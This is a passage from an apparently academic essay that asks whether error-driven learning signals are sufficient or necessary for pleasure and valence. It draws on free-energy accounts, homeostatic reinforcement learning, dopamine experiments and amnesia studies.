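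Suppose a person thinks her car has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and it wins. The error about winning is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The error about reward is 10 − 8 = 2 if the prize is 10 points, and 50 − 40 = 10 if it is 50. People's happiness followed the error about winning, which was the one useful for learning, more closely than the error about reward, although they took the size of the prize into account when choosing a car.

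That supports an account based on learning, but a model that only counted recent wins and losses did almost as well when the odds were stable and equally well when they kept changing. Happiness also didn't depend on how much people learned from each error. When the better car changed every 20 races, people learned about three times as fast, yet the errors affected their happiness slightly less. Faster learners were also not more strongly affected by errors than slower learners.

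### Valence as falling free energy

Seth's account of regulation had trouble with enjoyment, because removing an error only brings a variable back to its set point. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, propose a quantity that could fill the gap:

valence = −dF/dt

Free energy, F, is high when an organism's model of the world predicts its sensory signals badly. If F falls from 6 to 2 in one second, the average valence over that second is +4, and if it rises from 2 to 6 in one second, the average is −4. If F stays at 6, the valence is zero, however surprising the situation is.

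Joffily and Coricelli distinguish emotions by whether free energy is rising or falling, and whether that change is speeding up or slowing down. When free energy is falling, a fall that speeds up corresponds to hope and one that slows down to happiness. When it is rising, a rise that speeds up corresponds to fear and one that slows down to unhappiness. Relief occurs when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise.

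This kind of valence, unlike a reward prediction error, controls how much an organism learns from new evidence, so it is closer to the learning rate η in the three-factor rule than to the broadcast signal M. Rising free energy suggests that the world has changed, so the organism should rely less on its old estimates.

To test the idea, Joffily and Coricelli simulated a program that estimated how often a slot machine paid out a dollar. The true probability was 0.5 for 100 plays, then switched between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 plays before returning to 0.5. The program's estimate followed the switches when the program used valence, but settled at 0.5 when it didn't. The version with valence also used fewer variables than a program that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was.

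The definition of valence doesn't mention a body, and the formulation treats predictions about the body and the outside world in the same way. F can concern a slot machine or a friend's face as easily as blood glucose. But Joffily and Coricelli suggest that predictions about the body may be especially important to emotion, because organisms have to maintain homeostasis. *What is mood?* goes further and cites them to support the idea that emotions reflect uncertainty about the bodily consequences of action.

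A larger problem is that the simulated program has no preference for money. After a long run of losses, it might assign a probability of 0.1 to a payout. Another loss would then have a surprisal of about 0.1, and a win about 2.3. A win would therefore raise free energy and have negative valence, whereas a person in the gambling task would be delighted.

Joffily and Coricelli answer a similar objection with the example of an old friend who lives far away and suddenly appears at the door. The visit violates an expectation about where the friend is, which is unpleasant, but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones. A gambler could likewise have an abstract expectation of winning, but that expectation works as a desire, and the rate of change of free energy doesn't explain why she has it. Joffily and Coricelli attribute such expectations to evolution and experience. They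 also insist that tests of the theory must assume a particular model of what the person expects. This is reasonable, but it only helps if researchers choose the model before they know what the person felt.

### Whether the signal is enough for feeling

Schroeder holds that a learning signal is enough for reward and desire but not for pleasure, which also requires a process that senses changes in the signal. On his account, an animal without that process could want things and learn to get them without enjoying them.

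Carruthers thinks valence can be unconscious, and in *Pleasure and Desire* he gives the example of signals about sugar and fat that travel from the gut to regions below the cortex. He also thinks nearly all animals that can learn values have valence, including snails. His theory is therefore about what makes a feeling good or bad, and it leaves open what makes it a feeling. A snail could have valence in his sense without having affect. Joffily and Coricelli describe their program as a simulation of an emotional agent, which is a much weaker claim than saying it felt relief.

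The strict learning-signal view thus goes further than any of these authors do. Their views are closer to a more modest version, which says that a signal's role in learning and choice can make a creature's experience good or bad if the creature is already conscious. This version doesn't imply that a backgammon program has affect, because the program may not be conscious. It still conflicts with the stakes view over the chess player's disappointment.

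The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka argue that the evolution of unlimited associative learning drove the evolution of consciousness. They make this argument in *Living and experiencing* (2023), their reply to 14 commentaries on their theory. Unlimited associative learning is open-ended and lets an animal build new associations on old ones. For example, a dog might learn that a particular combination of sound and smell means food, and then that a new gesture predicts that combination.

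One proposal treats unlimited associative learning as a marker of minimal consciousness, a sign that the evolutionary transition to it has taken place. But a marker of consciousness need not be what consciousness consists of. Smoke is a marker of fire, yet a machine can make smoke without burning anything. The proposal's claim that learning drove the evolution of consciousness is also historical, and doesn't imply that any system that learns this way must have experiences. The reply considers whether the marker picks out only a complex form of sentience, so that simpler animals might feel without it.

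The living body also matters to Ginsburg and Jablonka. Their reply begins with the relation between life and sentience, and they introduce the word "vivaciousness" for the turbulent, flexible way living things explore possibilities and stabilise some of them. A marker that biologists developed for animals may not work for a program that learns but isn't alive. They therefore give the sufficiency claim less support than their emphasis on learning might suggest.

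### One signal for food, money and praise

The learning-signal view is attractive mainly because it explains why such different things can feel good. Food, money and praise have little in common physically, but each can be better or worse than expected, change what a person values and affect what she does next. The same explanation could extend to music and satisfied curiosity. A defender of the stakes view has to connect each of them to the regulation of the body.

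Carruthers describes how things might acquire value. Natural selection fixed the value of some things, including food when one is hungry and, in humans, signs that other people like or admire one. Other things gain value by association. Someone who is sick after eating chicken salad, for example, may find chicken disgusting for weeks. On this account, praise can be pleasant without correcting anything in the recipient's body. The account also helps explain why Godfrey-Smith's spider leaves the safety of his den to find a mate, since mating has adaptive value even when it endangers his body.

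Social feelings do not always follow private gain either. In *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) found that people's happiness depended on a partner's rewards as well as their own. Unequal results made people less happy on average, even when they received more than their partner.

Appealing to adaptive value, however, makes the explanation depend on living things again. On Carruthers' theory, valence has the role it does because it carries information about what helps organisms survive and reproduce. A backgammon program has no ancestors that survived by learning to value a win. If training takes the place of natural selection, as one could argue, the signal would represent whatever the programmer chose to reward.

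The main thing this view still has to explain is which error signals are affective. Many error signals adjust perception or movement without any obvious feeling. Calling the others "evaluative" labels the difference without explaining it. Schroeder's criterion is that a signal follows the rules of reinforcement learning, but the errors in a backgammon program follow those rules too. Joffily and Coricelli's definition in terms of free energy is broader still, because free energy also falls when someone works out that a wall in dim light is grey.

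In *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026), David Balduzzi, who thinks valence occurs only in systems that sustain themselves, raises a related objection to accounts based on rates of change. Balduzzi asks what fixes their reference point, other than a goal or set point the modeller has chosen. In the gambling task, expectation is part of the answer. It explains why winning £1 is disappointing when the alternative was £5, but not why more money is better than less. That depends on r, which the formula doesn't specify.

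## Reward as the reduction of bodily need

One way to specify r is to derive it from the state of the body. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed a theory of this kind, drive reduction, in 1943. He defined a need as a departure of the body from its best condition, and a drive as the process that turns a need into behaviour. He argued that food strengthens the behaviour that obtained it because eating reduces the drive. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it couldn't explain some common observations. Animals sometimes push a bodily variable away from its best level when nothing is wrong with them. They also work for things that reduce no drive, such as a light that predicts food. Food injected into a vein doesn't reward them, even though it meets the need.

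Keramati and Gutkin designed homeostatic reinforcement learning partly to repair Hull's theory. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that theories of homeostasis specify what a body needs but mostly don't explain how an animal learns where to find it. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the body supplies the standard of good and bad that the learning machinery uses.

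### Computing reward from a deficit

The model treats the condition of the body as a point H in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. The set point H* is another point in that space. Drive is the distance between them:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i and h*ᵢ is its set point. The exponents n and m control how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from the set point. If an outcome such as a meal changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

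r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that n = 4, m = 2 and glucose is the only variable. Drive is then the square of the deficit. A meal that raises glucose by 2 units has these effects:

| Deficit before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The last animal was already at its set point, so the meal pushes its glucose 2 units too high and counts as a punishment. This fits the fact that food is more pleasant when one is hungry. Larger meals are not always better. At a deficit of 4, a meal of 4 gives a reward of 16, but a meal of 8 gives none, because it leaves a surplus as large as the deficit it removed. Several earlier models defined reward as the amount of food multiplied by the level of deprivation, so it would have kept growing with meal size.

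In the model, a large need also reduces the value of meeting a smaller one. Suppose an animal has a food deficit of 4 and no other need, so that the meal of 2 is worth 12. If the animal also has a water deficit of 10, the meal lowers its drive only from about 101.3 to 100.1, and so is worth about 1.2. Keramati and Gutkin point to evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

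The curve of the drive function also makes the animal cautious. At a deficit of 4, a guaranteed meal of 2 is worth 12. An even chance of a meal of 4 or no meal has an average worth of only 8, although both options provide the same amount of food on average.

Seth's account of regulation lacked a quantity that could correspond to enjoyment, and this definition of reward supplies one. Reward is positive whenever the deficit is shrinking, even if a large deficit remains.

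Keramati and Gutkin also connect their model to the free energy principle by proposing that drive is equivalent to the surprisal of a bodily state. Reward is then a fall in surprisal, which resembles Joffily and Coricelli's definition of valence. Unlike Joffily and Coricelli's slot-machine program, an animal in Keramati and Gutkin's basic model has a lasting preference because its set point stays fixed, so it still needs food even after it gets used to starving.

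### From reward to prediction error

The reward r now goes into the usual formula, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose an animal has always found a certain meal when its deficit was 10, and so expects a reward of 36. One day it finds the meal when its deficit is only 4. If nothing further is due after the meal, the error is:

δ = 12 + 0 − 36 = −24

A meal can bring an animal closer to its set point and still produce a strongly negative prediction error if the animal expected a much larger improvement. The error measures the difference between the actual and expected improvement, not how well the body is doing.

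Such an error should disappear with experience. In the model, the situation s includes both the body's condition and the surroundings, so the animal can learn one value for the meal when very hungry and another when slightly hungry. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version in which the animal learns what each action delivers, then works out the reward from its current deficit.

Adding learning deals with two of the difficulties in Hull's theory. A light that predicts food acquires value in the same way as the tone that predicted juice. The model can also explain why a healthy animal would disturb its own body. Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same distinctive cue each time. The rats' temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the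 cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated this with an agent that could either warm itself or do nothing after the cue. Warming moved its temperature away from the set point for a while, but made the total deviation over the following day smaller. The agent therefore received more reward when it warmed itself, and it learned to do so.

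### Maximising reward and minimising deviation

Keramati and Gutkin prove that the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its set point, provided that the animal discounts the future (γ below 1). Their proof covers every route through the space of bodily variables that ends at the set point. Let D₀ be the drive at the start. When the rewards along a route are added up, most of the terms combine, leaving:

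total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

Because the animal cannot change D₀ and 1 − γ is positive, the route with the least drive must have the most reward.

An animal with a deficit of 4 starts with a drive of D₀ = 16. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the animal eats two meals of 2 in a row, its drive falls to 4 and then to 0. The rewards are 12 and 4, and the discounted total is 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 15.6. If it instead lets its deficit grow to 10 and then eats a single meal of 10, the rewards are −84 and +100. The total is then only −84 + 0.9 × 100 = 6, so the animal does better by eating at once.

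If γ is 1, both routes earn 16. So does every other route from a deficit of 4 to the set point, because any reward the animal loses when its drive rises is fully regained when the drive falls again. An animal that didn't discount would have no reason to avoid coming close to starvation, as long as it ate eventually. Keramati and Gutkin suggest this is one reason animals prefer earlier rewards to later ones.

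The theorem gives a biological rationale for seeking reward but doesn't depend on anything biological. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) arrives at the same reward signal for a general class of problems in which an agent manages a running stock of some quantity, such as bodily need.

The theorem also doesn't require any actual danger. In another simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started an agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit in either direction on each trial. Long runs in one direction were unlikely, and each step away from the set point brought a punishment that made the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million trials, it never got more than 40 units away. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain how animals could learn to avoid lethal conditions without experiencing them. But the agent learned from its measured distance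 to the set point, and it would have learned the same thing if that distance had represented something harmless.

The theorem equates two objectives, neither of which is defined in terms of feeling, and it doesn't indicate which quantity in the model would correspond to affect. If an animal's deficit stays at 10 and it expects no food, its drive is 100, while r and δ are both zero. If its hunger feels bad the whole time, drive best matches that feeling. Drive is also the closest of the three to Damasio's idea of feeling as a grade for how well the body is doing. The enjoyment of an expected meal fits r better, as in Carruthers' account, and disappointment with a meal worth less than expected fits δ, as in Schroeder's. All of these positions are compatible with the model's equations.

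### Saccharin and food delivered to the stomach

The main objection to drive reduction is that some rewards don't reduce a bodily need, and reducing a need isn't always rewarding. Animals seek saccharin, which is sweet but contains no usable energy. Food injected into a vein provides energy without rewarding the animal, and in some experiments the same was true of food delivered straight to the stomach.

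McFarland demonstrated the second half of this problem with water in 1969. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water to drink. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key began to deliver water. One group received this water by mouth and soon switched to the yellow key, pecking less as their thirst went away. For the other group, the yellow key sent the same amount of water directly into the stomach, and the animals never switched to it. Yet water in the stomach did quench thirst. When McFarland delivered different proportions of the water by each route, when the animals stopped depended only on the total amount.

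Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain can't wait for digestion before it computes a reward. It uses the taste and smell of food to estimate the effect on the body, and they write this estimate as K̂:

r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body itself still changes by the true amount, K. For an animal with a deficit of 10, the two quantities combine as follows:

| | Estimated effect (K̂) | Actual effect (K) | Reward | Deficit afterwards |
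| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nourishing food by mouth | 2 | 2 | 36 | 8 |
| Saccharin by mouth | 2 | 0 | 36 | 10 |
| Food injected into a vein | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

This explains both halves of the objection, and it fits the immediate response of dopamine neurons to unexpected food. But it also changes the theory, because reward now depends on the estimated reduction of a need, and an actual reduction is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The theorem holds only while the estimates are unbiased. An animal that consistently overestimated the value of sweet things could maximise its computed reward while going hungry.

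The reply would explain very little if the estimate could take any value that suited the data. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, therefore add a rule for how it changes:

K̂ ← K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

If K̂ starts at 2, the learning rate ε is 0.1 and the food provides nothing, the estimate falls to 1.8 after one tasting and about 0.7 after ten. At a deficit of 10, those ten tastings would reduce the reward from 36 to about 13. Duriez and colleagues apply the rule to lithium chloride, which tastes like table salt to a rat and triggers a similar dopamine release when the animal lacks sodium, but does not relieve the shortage. In their simulations, agents with access only to lithium chloride soon drank very little of it. The researchers present this as a prediction for future experiments.

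Under this rule, the body sets the standard for reward and also provides the results that correct the brain's estimates. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that such results reach the dopamine system, by separating the taste of a drink from its later effect on the body. Thirsty mice came to prefer one fluid to another solely because it rehydrated them better, but not if the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area after the mice had drunk. So signals from the mouth aren't the only source of reward. Unlike the animals with water piped into their stomachs, however, these mice had tasted a drink with which they could associate the later benefit.

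Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, connects the taste-based estimate to pleasure. He suggests that the immediate hedonic response to food is a provisional estimate of how much good the food will do. This helps an animal learn, because digestion is so slow that by the time its results arrive, the animal has done many other things that might have caused them. To stop the early estimate from distorting what the animal learns in the long run, Dayan adds it to the prediction error in a form that cancels out:

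δ = r + [φ(s′) − φ(s)] + V(s′) − V(s)

Here φ is the value that taste suggests. Suppose a sweet taste raises φ from 0 to 1, and φ returns to 0 when digestion is complete. Before any other learning, the taste produces an error of +1. If the food is nourishing and digestion brings a reward of 1, the fall in φ cancels that reward, so the later error is zero. If the food is saccharin, no reward follows, so the later error is −1, which cancels the initial +1.

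If Dayan is right, the pleasure of a sweet taste is a forecast about the body. A defender of the stakes view can accept that. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is still part of a system for detecting fires, and pleasure in saccharin could likewise be part of how the body regulates energy, even though the forecast is wrong. But the defender can't say that each pleasant experience consists in the body getting closer to its set point.

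### Food that rewards a full animal

Even with estimates, the basic formula makes food unrewarding to an animal that knows it has had enough. People often eat dessert anyway. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T for very palatable food, which doesn't depend on drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

If T is 5, the meal that was worth −4 to an animal with no deficit is worth +1, so the animal keeps eating. In simulations, agents with access to such food settled at a level above their original set point.

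Read literally, T is a reward unrelated to any need, which the learning-signal view allows. When drive is the square of the deficit, adding T also has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, here 1.25 units, or making the animal underestimate its glucose by that amount. In both of these alternative readings, reward still comes from reducing an apparent need. How much the animal eats can't show which of the three readings is correct, so using overeating as evidence against the stakes view requires independent evidence about the set point or about what the brain detects.

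### Tests with more than one need

The model's most distinctive prediction is that the same substance can be a reward or a punishment depending on the state of the body. There was already evidence that reward signals change with that state. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats have their fill of either food or sucrose solution before choosing between them. Dopamine release fell for whichever one they had just consumed, and returned to its earlier pattern when the rats were hungry again. This shows that satiety can make a reward smaller, but not that it can turn a reward into a punishment.

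In *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger prediction by giving mice single drops of water or salt solution. When thirsty mice received water, they kept licking and their dopamine activity rose. When they received concentrated salt solution, they stopped licking at once, and their dopamine activity rose briefly before dropping below baseline. Both patterns reversed when the same mice were short of salt.

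Ozawa and colleagues reproduced these results with a version of the model that had two variables, water and sodium. For a thirsty mouse, the excess salt in a drop of concentrated salt solution increases drive by more than the water reduces it, so the reward and the prediction error are both negative. With a weaker solution, the water has the larger effect and the error is slightly positive. The model matched the results only qualitatively. Dopamine activity also rose and fell with licking, so part of it may have reflected how vigorously the mice were drinking.

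Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) report in the preprint *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch* that as salt-depleted rats became satisfied, their dopamine responses to salt fell sharply just before their appetite for it did. One would expect this order if a fall in computed reward led the rats to stop, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

These experiments support the claim that bodily need helps set the reward signal. They measured licking, choices and dopamine, so they provide no direct evidence about what the animals felt.

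### What each view can take from the model

Homeostatic reinforcement learning helps the stakes view explain why more of something should be better than less, a question the gambling studies left open. In this model, more food is better only while the animal lacks food. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which extends the model to pairs of agents, describes the regulated quantities as fundamental to an agent's viability, so the target isn't arbitrary. Without a body to regulate, or something to replace it, the formula would have no r, and the learning machinery would have nothing to learn from.

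Defenders of the learning-signal view can respond that another variable could replace bodily need, because the equations work for a distance from any target. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people set themselves financial goals, which then act as set points. The same could apply to the chess player, whose defeat would leave her further from a goal she has adopted. The model would then cover her disappointment, but only by replacing a variable that keeps her alive with one that doesn't. Keramati and Gutkin were more cautious in their original paper, restricting the theory to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system and describing social rewards and novelty as a challenge for future work. They also accepted that survival may itself be a means to reproduction, which animals sometimes put first, as when parents sacrifice themselves.

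Defenders of the learning-signal view can also cite saccharin and intravenous food. An estimate of need reduction produces a reward even when the need remains, and removing a need produces no reward if the brain fails to register it. Learning therefore depends on the signal. The body still matters, because the estimate is about the body and later results can correct it. But defenders of the stakes view have to explain why the signal's connection to a real need should matter to feeling when the computation at the moment of tasting is the same without that connection.

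The model fits the combined view most closely, because it contains both a bodily need and an error that drives learning. It shows in detail how the two could work together. The combined view also claims that affect requires both, but nothing in the equations supports that.

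## Error-driven learning without feeling, and feeling without learning

Experiments are needed to test whether a learning signal is sufficient or necessary for affect. If error-gated plasticity were sufficient, people would feel something good or bad whenever an error changed their synapses. If it were necessary, feeling would disappear along with the plasticity. The evidence against sufficiency is fairly strong, but the evidence against necessity is weaker than it first looks, because experiments have removed only some kinds of learning.

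### Errors that adjust eye movements

When you turn your head to the left, your eyes turn to the right at nearly the same speed, which keeps the image steady on the retina. The balance organs of the inner ear drive this movement, called the vestibulo-ocular reflex. Its gain is the speed of the eyes divided by the speed of the head. If the head turns at 20 degrees per second and the eyes turn back at 16, the gain is 0.8 and the image slips across the retina at 4 degrees per second. New glasses can cause a slip like this by magnifying or shrinking the image, and the reflex usually adjusts to them.

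The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps to make the adjustment. Nerve fibres called climbing fibres connect a nucleus in the brainstem to the cerebellum's Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex. *Acquisition phase-specific contribution of climbing fiber transmission to cerebellum-dependent motor memory* says that climbing fibres are generally recognised as the main route for signals that correct errors of movement, but that their exact role in learning may vary.

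Kimpo, Rinaldi and colleagues studied these signals in monkeys and mice (*Gating of neural error signals during motor learning*, 2014). During training that raised the gain of the reflex, climbing-fibre activity on one trial predicted how the output of the cerebellum would change on the next. Activating the fibres with light to imitate an error was enough to create a motor memory. During training that lowered the gain, the fibres responded to errors just as strongly, but their activity didn't predict any change, and activating them produced no learning. An error signal can therefore reach the cerebellum without causing learning there.

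The training that raised the gain is a clear case of error-gated plasticity, and there is no sign that the errors are pleasant or painful. However, Kimpo and colleagues measured learning and neural activity, and their animals couldn't report what they felt. Conflicts between vision and balance can also make people seasick, so errors of this general kind are not always neutral. A better test would use people who could describe their feelings while an error they hadn't noticed was changing their movements.

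### Learning that spoils the result

Mazzoni and Krakauer came close to such a test in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (2006). Eighteen people, in two groups, moved a cursor towards targets on a screen by bending their wrists. The eight targets formed a circle, 45 degrees apart. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise, so anyone who aimed straight at a target missed it.

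After participants had missed twice, the experimenters explained the rotation to one group and told them to aim at the next target clockwise, so that the rotation would bring the cursor back to the one they wanted to hit. Their errors immediately fell almost to zero. But as they went on, they began to miss again, and the cursor drifted towards the neighbouring target they were aiming at.

Mazzoni and Krakauer's explanation is that the motor system predicts that the cursor will go where the person aims. When someone aims at the neighbouring target, the cursor goes to the target they want to hit instead. The person has succeeded, but the motor system has made a 45-degree prediction error, and it adapts to reduce that error. Suppose it has adapted by 10 degrees, so that the hand now moves 55 degrees clockwise instead of 45. The cursor then lands 35 degrees from the neighbouring target, which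 reduces the prediction error by 10 degrees, but it also lands 10 degrees away from the target the person wants to hit.

The second group faced the same rotation without being told about the strategy. Over the first 24 movements, the groups adapted at about the same rate, so knowing about the rotation and trying to cancel it did not slow adaptation. Later the strategy group became more erratic and adapted less overall. When the experimenters removed the rotation, both groups missed in the opposite direction, by an average of 14.4 degrees in the strategy group and 16.5 in the other. The strategy group also tried aiming at the neighbouring target with no rotation. They returned to normal aiming at once, which suggests that the earlier misses came from adaptation rather than a habit of aiming to one side.

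In interviews afterwards, everyone in the strategy group described frustration at getting worse at hitting the target they wanted. Nobody was aware of the separate error that had driven the adaptation, though that error was shrinking over the same movements.

This is the best evidence here against sufficiency, but people can have a feeling without knowing its cause, so the participants might have been unaware of the error and still have felt its effects. It is simpler to suppose that they correctly identified what frustrated them. The two kinds of learning are also less separate than the experiment suggests. According to *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, errors in the task engage both automatic adaptation and deliberate re-aiming.

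Even so, *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, a review of this research, associates conscious processes with reaching a goal and automatic ones with carrying out the movement the person has selected. A frustrated participant can respond by choosing a new aim. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, an experiment with 30 people, such changes of strategy could restore success after automatic adaptation had disrupted it. The error people felt was therefore the one they could correct by choosing differently, as the learning-signal view predicts.

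### Dopamine responses to a change of flavour

Defenders of the learning-signal view can set aside errors about eye and wrist movements more easily than errors carried by dopamine, their favourite example. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, recorded dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of rats that had learned to expect a certain number of drops of a certain flavour. The neurons fired more when extra drops arrived, as the standard theory predicts, but also when only the flavour changed.

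Suppose a rat values both flavours equally, at 1. If it expects one and gets the other, the reward prediction error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the neurons should not respond. *Hot off the press* (2018), from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, summarises an earlier experiment with the same result and concludes that errors about value are a special case of a more general signal that also covers errors about the sensory features of events.

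These valueless errors affect learning too. In *Optogenetic blockade of dopamine transients prevents learning induced by changes in reward*, Chang, Gardner and colleagues (2017) used light to suppress the brief rises in dopamine that accompany a surprise. The rats then failed to learn from either an unexpected extra reward or an unexpected flavour of equal value.

If the change of flavour left the rats indifferent, a burst of dopamine can change synapses without anything good or bad happening to the animal. But a rat that values two flavours equally might still enjoy a change, just as someone who likes tea and coffee equally may be glad of coffee after a week of tea. The experiments can't rule this out, because they measured only firing and learning. They still make it hard to locate valence in the dopamine signal alone, since the same neurons fire for a better drink and for a merely different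 one. If the first burst is pleasant and the second neutral, something else in the brain must make the difference.

### Liking a sweet taste without dopamine

Dopamine also seems unnecessary for at least some pleasures. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, injected rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, at a point where the fibres from two midbrain regions run close together. Most of the rats stopped eating. Such animals can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve beside food unless someone feeds them by tube.

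Berridge and Robinson analysed only the twelve rats that ate nothing throughout the tests. On average, these rats had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain, and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens. The losses varied widely, and only three rats had lost more than 99 per cent in both places.

Because the rats would not eat, the researchers ran solutions into their mouths through a tube and filmed their faces. Normal rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and rub their chins when they taste bitter quinine. Human babies make comparable faces on the day they are born. The rats without dopamine reacted to both tastes much as the ten control rats did, and they reacted more positively to strong sugar solution than to weak. The sedative diazepam made sweet tastes more attractive to them, as it does for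 normal rats.

Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for "wanting" a reward, the motivation to pursue it, but not for "liking" it. Berridge and Valenstein had earlier found that electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly without increasing their facial signs of liking. If anything, the rats reacted to the food with more disgust.

This result counts against Schroeder's view that pleasure depends on a dopamine signal. He could answer that the experiment measured dopamine in the neostriatum and accumbens but not in the cingulate cortex, where he thinks pleasure arises. It counts less against Carruthers's view, because an animal could represent the value of a taste without dopamine.

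The experiment doesn't show feeling without learning, however, because the rats could still learn. Berridge and Robinson gave eight of them a new sweet drink and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. At first the rats showed signs of liking the drink. After three pairings they gaped and shook their heads, as seven control rats did. Some form of plasticity had changed the value of the taste, even with almost no dopamine in the regions measured.

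Berridge and Robinson needed this result to defend facial reactions as a measure of liking. A rat whose forebrain has been disconnected still makes the basic faces to sweet and bitter tastes, so those faces alone could not rule out that the toxin had destroyed the pleasure and left a reflex. But disconnected rats don't change their faces after a taste has made them ill. The rats without dopamine did, so their forebrains were still influencing their reactions. The best evidence that their faces expressed more than a reflex is therefore also evidence that they could still learn. An animal that reacted but could no longer learn would be a better counterexample to the claim that feeling requires learning, though there would be less reason to believe that it felt anything.

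Berridge and Robinson put "liking" in quotation marks partly because they don't think reward processes have to be conscious. They also reviewed studies of people who took dopamine-blocking drugs, and concluded that conscious pleasure persists. In *Dissecting components of reward* (2009), Berridge and colleagues treat liking, wanting and learning as separable components of reward. If that is right, a theory that explains pleasure by its role in motivation and learning describes how the components usually work together, but it still has to explain why pleasure can remain when the other two change.

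### Sadness after the film is forgotten

People with severe amnesia can report their feelings, which rats can't. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) studied patients who couldn't form lasting memories of new events because the hippocampus was damaged on both sides of their brains. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, five patients and five healthy people watched funny film clips and sad ones about loss and death. They rated their emotions before the clips, straight afterwards, after a memory test, and about half an hour later.

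The clips lasted about 20 minutes, and the memory test came within ten minutes of the end. Healthy people remembered about 30 details of each, according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2010), a University of Iowa press release, while one patient remembered none. All five patients remained emotional well after their memories had faded. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips. She later couldn't recall any details, but she stayed sad for more than half an hour. Sadness usually fades with time in healthy people, but in two of the patients it did not.

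Five patients is a very small sample, but a larger study had a similar result. *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) compared 17 people with probable Alzheimer's disease to 17 healthy people of the same age, sex and education. The patients' sadness lasted for more than 30 minutes, even in those with no conscious memory of the films.

The patients could no longer store what had happened to them, but they could still learn in other ways. *Like a rolling stone*, a discussion of psychotherapy for people with profound amnesia, points out that they can still learn the emotional value of an experience and make decisions based on it. In a well-known case, the psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers when he shook hands with an amnesic patient. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that she was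 later reluctant to shake his hand, although she had no specific memory of the pin. The pain of the handshake had changed something in her brain, and this is the kind of plasticity that matters to the learning-signal view.

The film studies do show that an emotion can outlast any conscious memory of its cause. Several mechanisms could explain this. Rutledge's equation for happiness is a sum of past errors in which older errors count less, and a brain could keep such a total without remembering the events behind it. Damasio would look for the explanation in the body, where stress hormones and other effects of crying might persist after the clip ended. National Geographic also suggests that the patients' bodies may have given them a clue to how they felt. The studies described here did not determine which of these explanations is correct.

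### Why necessity is so hard to test

Neither the rats nor the patients had lost all plasticity, and no living brain does, so experimenters can't compare people with and without it. They can remove a chemical, such as dopamine, or a structure, such as the hippocampus, and see whether feeling survives. If it does, feeling doesn't require that chemical or structure, but it may still require plasticity of some kind.

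The error signal is separate from the change it causes. In the three-factor rule, the broadcast signal M can arrive as usual while a learning rate of zero leaves the synapse unchanged. If feeling accompanied M, it could continue while nothing was being learned. Blain and Rutledge's car-racing task provides some support for this, because faster learning did not make people's happiness more sensitive to their errors. A pinprick also hurts the first time, before the person has had a chance to use anything learned from it.

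These considerations count against the idea that a synaptic change is itself the feeling, but they don't show that a creature could feel without any signal capable of producing such a change. That possibility matters most for the combined view, because it is the only one of the three that requires a learning signal for affect.

### What a living body adds

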